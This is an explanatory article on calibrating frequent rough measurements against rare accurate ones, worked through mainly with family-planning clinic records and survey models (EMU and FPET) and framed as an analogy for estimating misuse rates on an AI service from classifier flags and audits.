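# Estimating AI misuse rates by calibrating usage logs against occasional audits

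## A frequent rough measure and a rare accurate one

Public agencies and companies often measure the same rate in two ways, using a rough measure they collect frequently and an accurate one they collect rarely. Statisticians combine the two by calibration. They estimate how the rough measure relates to the accurate one in periods that have both, then use that relation to correct the rough measure in periods without the accurate one.

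The best-documented case comes from family planning in low- and middle-income countries. Health ministries there want to know the modern contraceptive prevalence rate (mCPR), the share of women who use, or whose partner uses, a modern method of contraception. Household surveys measure this well, but large ones happen only every three to five years on average, according to Mooney, Alkema and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the use of family planning service statistics*. Clinics keep monthly records of the contraceptives they hand out, and analysts turn these into a yearly figure called Estimated Modern Use (EMU). A Bayesian model, the Family Planning Estimation Tool (FPET), combines the clinic records with the surveys.

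A company that runs an AI service has a similar problem. It wants to know the misuse rate, which is the share of conversations (or messages, or accounts) in a given period that meet a written definition of harmful use. An automated classifier checks every conversation and flags suspicious ones. The company also runs occasional audits, in which people carefully label a sample of conversations drawn with known probabilities.

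The clinic records and the flags are proxies, cheap and frequent measurements that move with the quantity of interest but contain errors. The flags are part of the service's telemetry, the data it routinely records. The survey and the audit are reference measurements, which an analyst uses to calibrate the proxies. Nobody observes the true rate directly, so the analyst estimates it from both kinds of measurement.

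A reference measurement is more accurate than the rough one, but it can still be quite inaccurate. In Ethiopia, a 2019 survey put the modern contraceptive prevalence rate at about 41% (95% confidence interval 37 to 44), and another programme's 2021 survey put it at 35% (32 to 38). Alkema, Susmann and Ray (2024), in *Temporal Models for Demographic and Global Health Outcomes in Multiple Populations*, point out that these intervals barely overlap and account only for sampling error, so one of the surveys may have some other error. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with a benchmark and found significant deviations in 29 of them.

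### Why a million biased records lose to a small random sample

Bias is the difference between a method's average result over many repetitions and the true value. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around that average, and the square root of an estimate's variance is its standard error. An estimate's mean squared error equals its squared bias plus its variance. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces the variance but not the bias.

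Suppose the true rate is 5%, but a million records give an estimate of 8% because the recording process adds 3 points. The standard error of that estimate is about 0.03 points, so the usual 95% interval runs from 7.95% to 8.05% and excludes the true rate. An unbiased random sample of 500 cases has a standard error of about 1 point, a third of the error in the million records. With a random sample of only 53 cases, the standard error would be about 3 points, the same size as the error in the records.

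Real surveys have gone wrong on this scale. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examined a survey that drew about 250,000 responses a week from Facebook users. By May 2021 it overestimated first-dose vaccination among US adults by 17 percentage points. Its estimate of the national rate in April was no more accurate than one from a simple random sample of 10 people. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a list of addresses, produced 95% intervals that contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

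Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for this kind of error:

error of the sample average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the data, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity across the population, and ρ is the correlation between a person's value and whether that person ended up in the data. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero, but self-selection does not, and even a tiny ρ can make an estimate much less accurate. Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for people who said they intended to vote for Donald Trump in 2016. With 1% of eligible voters in the data, (1 − f)/f is 99, and the mean squared error is 0.005² × 99 × σ², or roughly σ²/400. So 2.3 million responses give an estimate about as accurate as one from 400 random responses.

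Meng restricts this formula to data whose recorded values can be trusted, and the verdicts of a classifier that flags conversations on an AI service are often wrong. If the classifier runs on every conversation, f is 1 and the formula gives an error of zero. The flag count is still biased, however. No conversations are missing, so all of the bias comes from those the classifier misjudges, and more traffic does not reduce it.

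A biased measure may still be useful. Reinhart and Tibshirani, who ran the Facebook survey, replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that they had designed it to detect changes and compare places, which works if the bias stays constant or drifts slowly. They calculated that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as their survey did in late March 2021. They also found that the survey's figures rose in step with official ones within each state, but this is weak evidence, since cumulative vaccination can only go up and any two rising series agree in order. Bradley and colleagues had shown that the bias grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey exaggerated the rise as well as the level. A calibration made in January would therefore have been wrong by May, although rankings can remain accurate despite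 that sort of drift.

### Weighing one source against another

Bayesian statistics gives a rule for combining sources of unequal quality. The analyst starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for the unknown rate before seeing the new data, and updates it with the data to get a new distribution, called the posterior. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the model and the data.

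When the prior and the measurement error both follow normal distributions, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the new measurement, with weights proportional to the inverse variances of the prior and the measurement error. The posterior variance is one over the sum of those inverse variances. John D. Cook's *Posterior mean* (2026) uses the standard name for inverse variance, "precision", but "inverse variance" avoids confusion here because "precision" has an unrelated meaning for classifiers.

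If the prior for the modern contraceptive prevalence rate (mCPR) is centred on 40% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and a new survey gives 34% with a standard error of 2 points, the inverse variances are 1/16 and 1/4, so the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. The posterior mean is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 34 = 35.2%. The posterior variance is 1/(1/16 + 1/4) = 3.2, so the standard deviation is about 1.8 points and the 95% credible interval is about 31.7% to 38.7%.

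The rule depends on realistic variances. If an analyst combines the million records at 8%, using their nominal standard error of 0.03 percentage points, with a random sample of 500 that comes out at 5%, the records get more than 99.9% of the weight, and the combined estimate is 8% with a very small standard error. If the analyst accepts that the records may be off by about 3 points either way and enters that as their standard deviation, their weight falls to about a tenth and the estimate is 5.3%. Most of the work in the models that follow goes into finding a realistic value for that standard deviation.

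### Change over time and error in the data

The prior of 40%, give or take 4, might come from a survey four years ago that gave 40% with a standard error of 2. The true rate has moved by an unknown amount each year since. If those yearly movements are independent with a variance of 3, the variance has grown from 4 to 4 + 4 × 3 = 16, a standard deviation of 4. An assumption about how the true rate changes is called a process model. It covers every year, including years without observations, and is why estimates grow less certain as the last survey gets older.

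The data model describes how an observation departs from the true rate. *Temporal models for demographic and global health outcomes in multiple populations* (Susmann, Alexander and Alkema, 2021) showed that many models of mortality, fertility and contraceptive use share this two-part structure, though they were written down in very different ways. In the data model of Alkema and colleagues, a survey's variance is its sampling variance, which follows from the survey's design, plus further variance for mistakes in collecting and compiling the answers. Even a very large survey therefore gets limited weight. By default the errors centre on zero, which assumes that the surveys have no bias, and an analyst who doubts this has to model the bias explicitly.

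### Groups with little data

Some countries have more data than others, and so do some of an AI service's languages and products. A hierarchical model gives each group its own parameter and treats all the parameters as draws from a common distribution, whose centre and spread it estimates from the data. This is a compromise between estimating each group from its own data alone, which gives erratic results for small groups, and giving all groups the same value, which ignores real differences.

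The textbook example concerns radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. *Hierarchical (Multilevel) Models*, a set of University of Toronto lecture notes, analyses 919 measurements from 85 Minnesota counties on a logarithmic scale. The variance between houses in one county is 0.637, and the counties' true averages vary around a centre of 1.31 with a variance of 0.096. With the distribution of these true averages as the prior, the updating rule for normal distributions gives a county's own average a weight of n/(n + 6.6), where n is the county's number of measurements and 6.6 is the ratio of the two variances.

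Shrinkage pulls each county's estimate from its own average towards the common mean, and the pull is stronger when the county has fewer measurements. Anoka County has 52 measurements, so its own average gets 89% of the weight and its estimate hardly moves. Lac Qui Parle has two, so their average of 2.60 gets only 23% of the weight and the estimate drops to 1.61. Murray has a single measurement of 2.49, and a table in Rocke's *Multilevel Models* (2017) gives its estimate as 1.47.

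Shrinkage improves predictions by an amount that depends on the target. In *Multilevel (hierarchical) modeling*, Gelman (2005) left out one house at a time and predicted it from the rest, using a version of the model that included data on basements and soil uranium. The typical error was 0.79, against 0.84 with one common level for all counties and 0.86 with each county on its own. When he left out whole counties and predicted their averages, the typical error was 0.40, against 0.50 with the common level. The method also gives an estimate for a group with no data, with a suitably wider interval.

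Shrinkage depends on the groups being similar. If the houses in Lac Qui Parle really did have exceptionally high radon, 1.61 would be far too low. The estimate for a small group of users with an unusually high misuse rate would also be too low until an audit had sampled enough of their conversations.

### How a classifier errs

For flags, the data model has to describe two kinds of mistake. Imagine 100,000 conversations of which 500 are harmful, a misuse rate of 0.5%:

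| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 400 | 995 | 1,395 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 98,505 | 98,605 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier flags (400 of 500, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags (995 of 99,500, or 1%). Specificity is one minus the false positive rate, or 99%. Precision, as the term is used for classifiers, is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful (400 of 1,395, or about 29%).

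The two error rates are calculated separately, one among harmful conversations and the other among harmless ones. Precision is calculated among flagged conversations, which include both kinds, so it depends on how common misuse is. With 5,000 harmful conversations instead of 500 and the same error rates, precision would be about 81%. The flagged share in the table is 1.4%, nearly three times the misuse rate. An analyst who knows both error rates can calculate the misuse rate from the flagged share with a short formula, but in practice analysts only have estimates of those rates.

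### Carrying uncertainty through

That last difficulty is general. Suppose an audit finds that the records that gave 8% are 3 points too high, with a standard error of 1 point. If the next reading is also 8%, an analyst can subtract 3 points and report 5%. Treating the correction as exact gives an interval of 4.95% to 5.05%. To carry the uncertainty through, the analyst adds the variance of the correction to the variance of the reading, which widens the interval to about 3% to 7%. In larger models, software does this by simulation. It draws a plausible value of the bias from the posterior, uses it to correct the reading, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the corrected values gives the uncertainty.

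Every month's figure uses the same correction and so carries the same error. Averaging twelve corrected months therefore does not reduce the 1-point standard error, though an analyst who treated the errors as independent would report 0.3 points. The error cancels out of the difference between one month and the next, provided that the bias has not changed.

Demographic models in use differ in how fully they account for uncertainty. Susmann and colleagues compared two models of child mortality. The Global Burden of Disease model estimates some parameters in early stages and holds them fixed in the last stage, while the United Nations model estimates its parameters along with their uncertainty for the years that have data. FPET used to take each EMU figure without its own standard deviation. Mooney and colleagues have since given each figure one, so that less certain figures count for less.

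The single-country version of FPET still leaves out some uncertainty. Alkema, Susmann and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Statistical Modeling in Action for Estimation and Forecasting*, explain that it holds the parameters common to all countries at their point estimates from a global fit, so that a ministry's own staff can run the model on their country's data alone. The paper reports that the tool was still "reasonably well calibrated" in a validation exercise.

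## Turning clinic records into a yearly figure for contraceptive use

A clinic's records show what it handed out and how many people came in, but not how many women are using contraception. Weinberger and Magnani (2015) explain that paper registers track visits rather than individual clients, and that staff usually add up the totals by hand. Track20, a project that helps governments monitor family planning, developed the procedure that turns these totals into Estimated Modern Use (EMU). Mooney's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Advancing the Use of Service Statistics for Estimating Modern Contraceptive Use*, gives the fullest account of the procedure.

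Countries collect up to four types of record: contraceptives given to clients, contraceptives sent to facilities, visits, and current users. Records of contraceptives given to clients can miss sterilisation, which involves no product. Shipments to facilities can include stock still on the shelf. Visits include consultations about side effects. Counts of current users are already in the right unit, but clinics can count the same woman twice or keep her on the list after she has stopped.

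### From records to users

For short-acting methods, such as pills and injections, the analyst divides the recorded quantity by the quantity that protects one couple for a year. A woman who uses injections needs about four a year (Magnani, Ross and colleagues, 2018, *Can Family Planning Service Statistics Be Used to Track Population-Level Outcomes?*), so 40,000 injection visits represent about 10,000 users.

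Implants and intrauterine devices last for years, so the analyst also has to count women who received one earlier and still have it. Suppose clinics fit 1,000 implants a year for three years, and 95% of the women count as users in the year of fitting, 85% in the next year and 75% in the year after that. The third year then has 950 + 850 + 750 = 2,550 users.

Some women also had implants fitted before the records began. The procedure assumes that clinics fitted as many in each earlier year as in the first recorded year. It then multiplies this estimate of earlier users by 1 if the method was already well established, by 0.5 if its use was still growing, and by 0 if it was new. This is a crude guess. If an analyst wrongly treats an established method as new, EMU starts too low and then catches up as the records lengthen, which looks like growth in contraceptive use.

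### Supply that the records miss

Government records often leave out pharmacies, private hospitals and charities. The analyst corrects for this by dividing the number of users of each method by the share of supply that the records capture:

adjusted users = recorded users / Σ (reporting level × supply share)

The sum is over facility types. The reporting level is 1 for facilities that report fully, 0.5 for those that report partially, and 0 for those that do not report. The supply shares come mainly from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which ask women where they got their contraceptives.

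Suppose public clinics supply 60% of injections and report all of them, private hospitals supply 20% and are assumed to report half, and pharmacies supply 20% and report none. The records then capture 0.6 + 0.1 = 70% of supply, so 10,000 recorded users imply about 14,300 users in total. If private hospitals report only 30% of what they supply, the records capture 66% and the correct estimate is about 15,200.

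The correction is more sensitive to errors in the captured share when the records capture less. In one of Mooney's two anonymous case studies, the multiplier for pills reached about 3, meaning the records captured only about a third of the supply. If that share were 5 percentage points higher or lower, the multiplier would be about 2.6 or 3.5.

Finally, the analyst adds up the adjusted numbers of users for all methods and divides the total by the United Nations estimate of the number of women of reproductive age. In countries whose records cover only married women, the analyst divides by the number of married women instead.

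### A standard deviation for each observation

Older versions of the calculation fixed the supply shares at their values in the latest DHS. Mooney lets the shares change between surveys and simulates the uncertainty in the private-sector correction. Each run draws a set of supply shares and, from a distribution centred on 0.5, a reporting level for the partially reporting facilities. The spread of the resulting EMUs gives that year's standard deviation.

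In the case study with the large multiplier for pills, EMU rose from 8.2% in 2014 to 31.5% in 2022, and its standard deviation rose from 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. In the other country, the standard deviation was lowest in 2018, at 0.1 points, because the country had a DHS that year. By 2022 the standard deviation had grown to 0.5 points.

These standard deviations cover only the private-sector correction. The simulation treats the clinics' totals, the conversion to users and the population estimates as exact, although all of them can be wrong. EMU could therefore be more than a few tenths of a point from the true rate even when the standard deviation is 0.1 points.

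The simulation also produces a standard deviation for each yearly change in EMU. As Mooney writes the equations, the simulation draws the supply shares separately for each year, which may make this standard deviation too large. If an old survey understates the pharmacies' share, it probably does so by similar amounts in 2021 and 2022, so most of that error would cancel out of the change between them.

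### What FPET can estimate without the records

FPET can produce an estimate for every year from surveys alone. Its process model treats mCPR as demand (the share of women who use contraception or have an unmet need for it) multiplied by the proportion of that demand that modern methods satisfy. If demand is 60% and modern methods satisfy 70% of it, mCPR is 42%.

The model assumes that both parts rise slowly at first, then faster, and then level off below a ceiling. Alkema and colleagues write the yearly step for each part as:

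g(this year's level) = g(last year's level) + expected change + deviation

The function g transforms the scale so that the level always stays between 0 and 100%. The expected change depends on how close the country is to its ceiling. Countries early in the transition have little data about their ceilings, so a hierarchical model estimates them partly from data on similar countries.

Deviations allow a country to move faster or slower than expected, and they persist:

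this year's deviation = ρ × last year's deviation + a new random shock

Here ρ is between 0 and 1. If it were 0.5, a year of unusually fast growth would lead, on average, to half as much extra growth the next year and a quarter as much the year after. Growth returns to its normal pace, but the level of use stays higher than it would otherwise have been.

After the last survey, the model has no new information about the shocks, so it can only continue the expected curve and let the latest deviation fade. A stall or acceleration that starts after that survey does not appear in the estimates until the next survey. Clinic records can fill this gap. In Mozambique, where EMU was growing faster than the surveys implied, adding EMU to the model raised the 2020 estimate by 6.8 percentage points, according to *Using family planning service statistics to inform model-based estimates* (Cahill, Sonneveldt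 and colleagues, 2021).

The survey data model determines how closely the curve follows each survey. It allows for sampling error and up to three other kinds of error in each survey. One depends on the survey programme, since some programmes give more variable results than others. Another applies if the survey covered a somewhat different population, such as women who have ever been married instead of women who are married now. The last is an outlier error, which the model keeps near zero unless a survey is far out of line with the others. In Burundi, for example, a national survey from 2012 gave a much higher rate than the DHS surveys around it, and it has little effect on FPET's curve.

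By default, DHS surveys without known quality problems get no outlier error, so they anchor the estimates. The DHS also supplies the market shares for the private-sector correction in EMU. Alkema and colleagues report that the US government's cuts to foreign aid ended the DHS programme, which leaves other surveys and the clinic records without their main reference measurement.

### Levels that miss and trends that roughly follow

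Magnani and colleagues tested how well EMU matches survey-based estimates in 22 countries. They used three of the four record types, leaving out shipments to facilities. For each country, they fitted a straight line to the EMUs and another to the survey-based estimates for the same years, then compared the lines' heights and slopes. The table gives the median across countries.

| | Given to clients | Visits | Current users |
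|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Countries | 21 | 7 | 8 |
| Typical total error (percentage points) | 7.0 | 9.6 | 18.6 |
| Error in level (% of mCPR) | 31 | 35 | 58 |
| Error in slope (percentage points a year) | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Most of the error in EMU was in its level, which was usually too low. When calculated from records of contraceptives given to clients, EMU was below the survey-based estimate in every year in 14 countries and above it in every year in five. In two others, it was above the estimate in some years and below it in others. No single correction would therefore work for all countries.

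A type of clinic record can give a poor estimate of the level of contraceptive use and still give a good estimate of its trend. In the seven countries that had both client and current-user records, the current-user records had a larger typical total error (22 points, against 10 for the client records) but a smaller error in slope (0.8 points a year, against 1.6).

Magnani and colleagues conclude that the records track trends "fairly accurately", which seems generous. In the world's 69 poorest countries, mCPR was rising by an estimated 0.7 points a year before 2012, so an error of about 1 point a year can be larger than the trend. However, some of the error may come from the benchmark, a smooth curve that the United Nations had fitted to surveys. Some of the series were also only three or four years long.

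Errors in the slope matter less if they are as likely to be positive as negative. Cahill and colleagues compared yearly changes in EMU with those in survey-based estimates for 22 countries and found that the differences centred on zero. Their standard deviations ranged from 2 points for shipments to facilities to 9 points for current users. The 52 differences for contraceptives given to clients had a standard deviation of 4 points. Even if all 52 were independent, their average would have a standard error of about 0.55 points, so there could still be a steady bias about as large as a normal year's growth.

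### Correcting the level in two runs

An earlier version of FPET tried to correct the level of EMU directly. The analyst first ran the model on surveys alone and compared the result with EMU to estimate the bias. The analyst then ran the model again with the corrected EMUs included, which could affect the trend after the last survey. A country needed at least three years of records, including one year that overlapped with a survey period and one after the latest survey.

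If the records and the survey overlapped in only one year, any unusual error in that year would carry into the correction for every later year. Cahill and colleagues also objected that the design did not directly use the match between changes in EMU and changes in mCPR, and that it was not well understood how large its error variances should be. In 2021 they replaced it with a model of yearly changes, which runs once and needs two years of records, with no survey overlap required.

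### What taking differences removes

Let p be the true rate in a given year, b a constant bias and e a random error. Then EMU, written z, is:

z(t) = p(t) + b + e(t)

Subtracting the previous year's figure gives:

z(t) − z(t−1) = p(t) − p(t−1) + e(t) − e(t−1)

The bias b cancels out, whatever its size, so the analyst never has to estimate it. This fits the case Alkema and colleagues have in mind. If the records miss sterilisation, and 5% of women rely on it every year, EMU is always 5 points too low, but its yearly changes are right.

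If the bias changes from one year to the next, differencing does not remove that change. Suppose mCPR stays at 40% while better reporting raises the share of use that the records capture from 70% to 75%. Without an adjustment, EMU rises from 28% to 30%, and the model includes 2 points of growth even though mCPR did not change.

A proportional bias also remains after taking differences. If the records always capture 70% of use, then z = 0.7p, and a true rise of 2 points appears as 1.4. Missing private-sector supply tends to produce this kind of error, so correcting for it matters even when only the changes are used. Taking differences of logarithms would remove a constant proportional bias, since log z(t) − log z(t−1) equals log p(t) − log p(t−1). But it would not remove a constant additive bias, and FPET uses differences in percentage points.

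Subtracting one year's figure from the next also adds noise. If the random errors in the two years are independent and each has variance s², their difference has variance 2s². If the error in each year's EMU has a standard deviation of 1 point, the error in the change has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, twice the 0.7 points of growth in a typical year before 2012. If errors persist from one year to the next, with correlation r, the variance of the difference falls to 2s²(1 − r).

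### Neighbouring changes share an error

The changes from 2020 to 2021 and from 2021 to 2022 both use the EMU for 2021. If that figure is 2 points too high, the earlier change is 2 points too high and the later one is 2 points too low. If the yearly errors are independent and each has variance s², the errors in neighbouring changes have covariance −s² and correlation −0.5.

The published descriptions of the model do not mention this. Cahill and colleagues, Mooney and colleagues and Alkema and colleagues all give each yearly change its own normal distribution and specify no covariance between one change and the next. FPET does allow for correlated errors in one of its survey programmes, which interviews some of the same women repeatedly, so the method could allow for them here too.

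If the errors in the yearly figures are random, they mostly cancel over four years, because the total change depends only on the first and last EMU. The error variance of that total change is 2s². A model that treats the four yearly changes as independent adds four variances of 2s² and gets 8s². This doubles the standard deviation and gives the records too little weight.

If the bias moves up or down at random each year, the errors in the yearly changes are independent, as the model assumes. But if reporting improves steadily for several years, every recorded change is too high and the errors accumulate. The model would then overstate the records' reliability, and its intervals after the last survey would be too narrow. The newest version estimates a separate error variance for each country and record type, but a larger variance cannot correct errors that are consistently in the same direction.

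## Modelling how far each country's records can be trusted

FPET treats the yearly change in EMU as an imprecise measurement of the yearly change in mCPR, so how much the clinic records affect the estimate depends on how much error the model allows for. If it allows for too little, a jump in clinic reporting shows up in the estimate as growth in contraceptive use that never happened. If it allows for too much, the records barely affect the estimate, and a ministry gains little by adding them.

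In the 2021 model, Cahill and colleagues gave each of the four record types its own error variance and used it in every country:

Δz ~ Normal(Δp, σ²)

The formula means that the change in EMU from the previous year (Δz) is normally distributed around the change in the true mCPR (Δp), with an error whose standard deviation is σ. For each record type, σ is the square root of the average squared difference between yearly changes in EMU and in the survey-based estimates. It is 4 percentage points for contraceptives given to clients.

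Averaging squared errors gives large errors a lot of influence. If the errors had a standard deviation of 1 point in three countries and 8 points in a fourth, the pooled standard deviation would be about 4 points. The model would then give far too little weight to the first three countries' records and far too much to the fourth's.

Mooney makes this objection to the 2021 model and describes a newer one that estimates a separate error for each country. AlkemaLab, which publishes the FPET software, lists the newer model as its current approach to clinic records.

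### An error with two parts

The newer model has two lines:

Δz ~ Normal(Δp, s² + σ²)

log σ ~ Normal(θ, τ²)

Each yearly change in EMU has its own standard deviation s, which comes from the simulation of the private-sector correction and is treated as known in the model. σ covers all other errors, such as miscounted visits or changes in how many clinics report. It has one value for each combination of country and record type, which stays the same from year to year. The variances add because the model assumes the two kinds of error are independent.

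The line for log σ makes the model hierarchical. For each record type, θ is the average of log σ across countries. The standard deviation of log σ between countries is τ, which all four record types share. Using the logarithm keeps σ positive and makes a country with twice the typical error as likely as one with half the typical error.

Separating s from σ changes what a mismatch between EMU and mCPR implies about σ. Suppose EMU rises by 3 points more than mCPR. If s was 3 points that year, the private-sector correction alone could explain the gap, and σ may still be small. If s was 0.2 points, the gap is evidence that σ is large.

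The importance of s varies between countries. Given the standard deviations of EMU in Mooney's two case studies, s could be at most about 0.7 points in one country and 1.7 in the other. If σ is 1.7 points, an s of 0.7 would contribute about 15% of the error variance, while an s of 1.7 would contribute half.

Clinic records usually cover married and unmarried women together, but the 2021 model used them only to estimate use among married women. The newer model compares EMU with the mCPR of whichever group the records cover, so the records can also change the estimate for unmarried women.

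### Typical errors for each record type

Mooney's database contains 344 EMU observations from 23 countries. Only the years before a country's latest survey are useful for estimating θ and τ, because later years have no survey to compare with. This leaves 203 observations from 19 countries.

The prior for each θ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The prior for τ is a half-Cauchy with scale 1, which allows only positive values, puts half its probability below 1 and has a long upper tail. The model expresses rates as proportions, so a θ of 0 means a typical error of 100 percentage points. This is a strange centre for errors of a few points, but the prior is wide enough for the data to dominate. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations suggests that the prior on θ raises the typical σ by about 8% for client records and 13% for shipments to facilities.

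The estimate of θ for client records is −4.06. Since exp(−4.06) is about 0.017, the typical σ is 1.7 percentage points. The table shows the other estimates, converted in the same way, and compares them with those from 2021.

| | Given to clients | Shipped to facilities | Visits | Current users |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **2021 model** | | | | |
| Observations | 52 | 16 | 21 | 25 |
| σ, in points | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
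| **Newer model** | | | | |
| Observations | 73 | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| Typical σ, in points | 1.7 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| 95% credible interval for typical σ | 1–3 | 3–10 | 1–6 | 2–8 |
| Root mean square of σ across countries | 3.5 | 12.7 | 5.8 | 9.1 |

The estimate of τ is 0.84, so under the model about two-thirds of countries should have a σ within a factor of exp(0.84), or about 2.3, of the typical value for their record type. For client records, that range is about 0.7 to 4 points. Record type is therefore only a rough guide to quality. By these estimates, a randomly chosen country with facility records would have a smaller σ than a randomly chosen country with client records about one time in seven.

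The typical σ is a median, whereas the 2021 figures are root mean squares, so they are not directly comparable. For a closer comparison, the last row of the table gives the root mean square that the newer model implies, which is about twice the median because countries vary so much.

On that basis, the two models give similar estimates for client records (4 and 3.5 points) and current users (9 and 9.1). Client records probably did not become much more accurate after 2021; the newer model just no longer applies an average dominated by the worst countries to all the others.

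Records of shipments to facilities had the smallest error of any record type in the 2021 estimates but have the largest in the newer model. The 2021 figure used 16 observations and the newer one 30, and Mooney notes that one country's facility records vary much more than another's, so a few countries could determine the result in either data set. There is some reason to expect shipments to be noisy, since a large delivery that clinics hand out over two years raises EMU in the first year and lowers it in the second. But with so few observations, the order of the record types could easily change again.

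This uncertainty had little effect on Mooney's estimates for 2023, because the results by record type cover only client, visit and user records. It would matter to a ministry that had only shipment data.

### How much a country's own history counts

On average, the database has about six observations for each country and record type. Six countries have two or fewer for at least one type. Four of the 23 countries had no data in the training set, so the model cannot learn from past comparisons between EMU and surveys in those countries.

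FPET estimates a country's σ partly from how closely its records have matched surveys in the past, and shrinks the estimate towards the typical value for that type of record. Suppose the root-mean-square difference between a country's client records and the survey-based changes is 4 points, and s is negligible. With six independent observations, the country's own figure gets a weight of roughly 88% on the logarithmic scale, and the estimate of σ is about 3.6 points. With two, the weight is roughly 63% and the estimate about 2.9 points. A country with no history gets a distribution for σ centred on 1.7 points.

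The shrinkage is weak because τ is large. When countries differ so much, the average of the others is a poor guide to any one of them, so the model relies on the country's own data even when there is little of it. But a standard deviation calculated from only two observations is commonly wrong by a factor of about 1.9. If a country happens to have two good years before the survey, the model will give its records too much weight afterwards.

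FPET estimates σ together with mCPR, so observations after the last survey can also affect σ. If EMU suddenly grows much faster than forecast, the cause could be a real acceleration or poor records, and the model attributes part of the gap to each. This gives some protection against a single outlier, but it also weakens the response to a real surge in contraceptive use, which is one of the things a ministry most wants to detect.

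### From an error to an estimate

The weighted average for normal distributions shows roughly how much these errors matter. Suppose that, without the clinic records, FPET expects mCPR to grow by 1 point this year, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Suppose also that EMU grows by 3 points and s is 1 point.

For client records with the typical σ of 1.7, the error variance is 1² + 1.7² = 3.89. The weight on EMU is 1/(1 + 3.89), or about 0.20, so the estimated growth is 1 + 0.20 × 2 = 1.4 points. Its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.89.

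Shipments to facilities have a typical σ of 6.3, which gives an error variance of 40.7 and a weight of 0.02. The records therefore have almost no effect on the estimated growth, which is 1.05 points with a standard deviation of 0.99.

Differences between countries can matter as much as differences between record types. A country whose client records are better than usual might have a σ of 0.7, which would put its estimated growth at about 1.8 points. With a σ of 4, the estimate would be about 1.1 points.

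The 2021 model would have nearly reversed the result for the two record types. With an error of 4 points for client records and 2 for shipments, and no separate s, it would have given estimates of about 1.1 and 1.4 points.

These effects build up. If the client records were above the forecast by 2 points a year for four years, and the years were independent, the records would raise the final estimate by about 1.6 points. FPET also assumes that unusually fast growth tends to persist, so the actual effect could be larger.

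### Predicting surveys the model had not seen

The analysts tested both versions of the model by removing each country's latest survey and predicting it from the earlier ones, with and without the clinic records. This imitates the situation in which a ministry would use the model.

Cahill and colleagues did this for 24 countries. Adding EMU reduced the root mean square error (RMSE), a measure of the typical size of the prediction errors, from 4.2 to 3.9 points. The 95% intervals contained 22 of the 24 surveys (92% coverage) both with and without EMU.

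They also calculated an interval score, for which lower is better. The score is the width of the interval, plus a penalty if the survey falls outside it. For a 95% interval, the standard penalty is 40 times the distance by which the survey misses. The average score fell from 26.9 to 22.2 points, an improvement of 17%, but the heavy penalty makes this result depend on very few surveys. If the surveys outside the intervals had missed by about 3 points less in total, that alone would explain the improvement.

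Mooney repeated the exercise with the newer model:

| | Married, surveys only | Married, with EMU | Unmarried, surveys only | Unmarried, with EMU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Test surveys | 23 | 23 | 22 | 22 |
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 95.7% | 95.7% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| Mean error (points) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Mean absolute error (points) | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| RMSE (points) | 3.7 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

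The thesis describes the model with EMU as "consistently" better across all measures, but coverage for married women and the rounded mean absolute error for unmarried women did not change. The rise in coverage from 90.9% to 95.5% is a difference of one survey, since the intervals contained 20 of 22 without EMU and 21 of 22 with it.

An RMSE based on 23 surveys has a standard error of about 15%, or half a point, which is more than twice the 0.2-point improvement. That comparison overstates the uncertainty about the improvement, because both versions predicted the same surveys and probably made similar errors. The published averages are not enough to calculate the standard error of the difference.

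Errors in the test surveys also make the gains look smaller. The 2019 Ethiopian survey had a standard error of about 1.8 points. If this was typical of the test surveys, the model's own error for married women fell from about 3.2 to 3.0 points, a still modest reduction of 7% instead of 5%.

The mean errors give a reason for caution. In 2021, the mean error was 1.7 points with surveys alone and 1.4 with EMU added, where a positive error means the predictions were too low. In both later comparisons, EMU also raised the average prediction, which had been slightly too low with surveys alone. Steadily improving clinic reporting would also raise the predictions, and this would look like an improvement whenever the model was predicting too little. Judging by the rounded figures, the upward shift in the average prediction accounts for roughly a third of the reduction in mean squared error in 2021,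 but very little of the reduction for married women in the later test.

Forecasts from surveys alone have also been too high. Alkema and colleagues removed all surveys from 2020 onwards and compared the predictions for 2024 with estimates that used every survey. The median prediction for married women was 1.8 points too high. When growth slows in this way, records that push most estimates upwards would make the predictions worse. The team did not run this test with clinic records, so it is unclear whether the records would have revealed the slower growth.

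In the same comparison, the previous version of FPET had a median absolute error of 4.0 points for married women, and the current version has 2.4. The changes between versions improved five-year forecasts more than adding EMU data from clinic records improved predictions of the latest survey, although the two tests measure somewhat different things.

### Where the records changed the estimates

Average accuracy is weak evidence of accuracy in the countries where the records change the estimates most. Mooney compared estimates for 2023 with and without EMU. Client records had the largest effects, from lowering an estimate for married women by 3.7 points to raising one by 4.2. Visit records changed an estimate by at most 1.7 points, and current-user records by at most 1.5.

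The increase of 4.2 points was in what Mooney calls Country A. Its last survey was in 2018, and its client records continue to 2022. The records grew faster than the survey-based forecast, and s was small. Adding them raised the 2023 estimate by 3.5 points for all women, 4.2 for married women and 0.7 for unmarried women.

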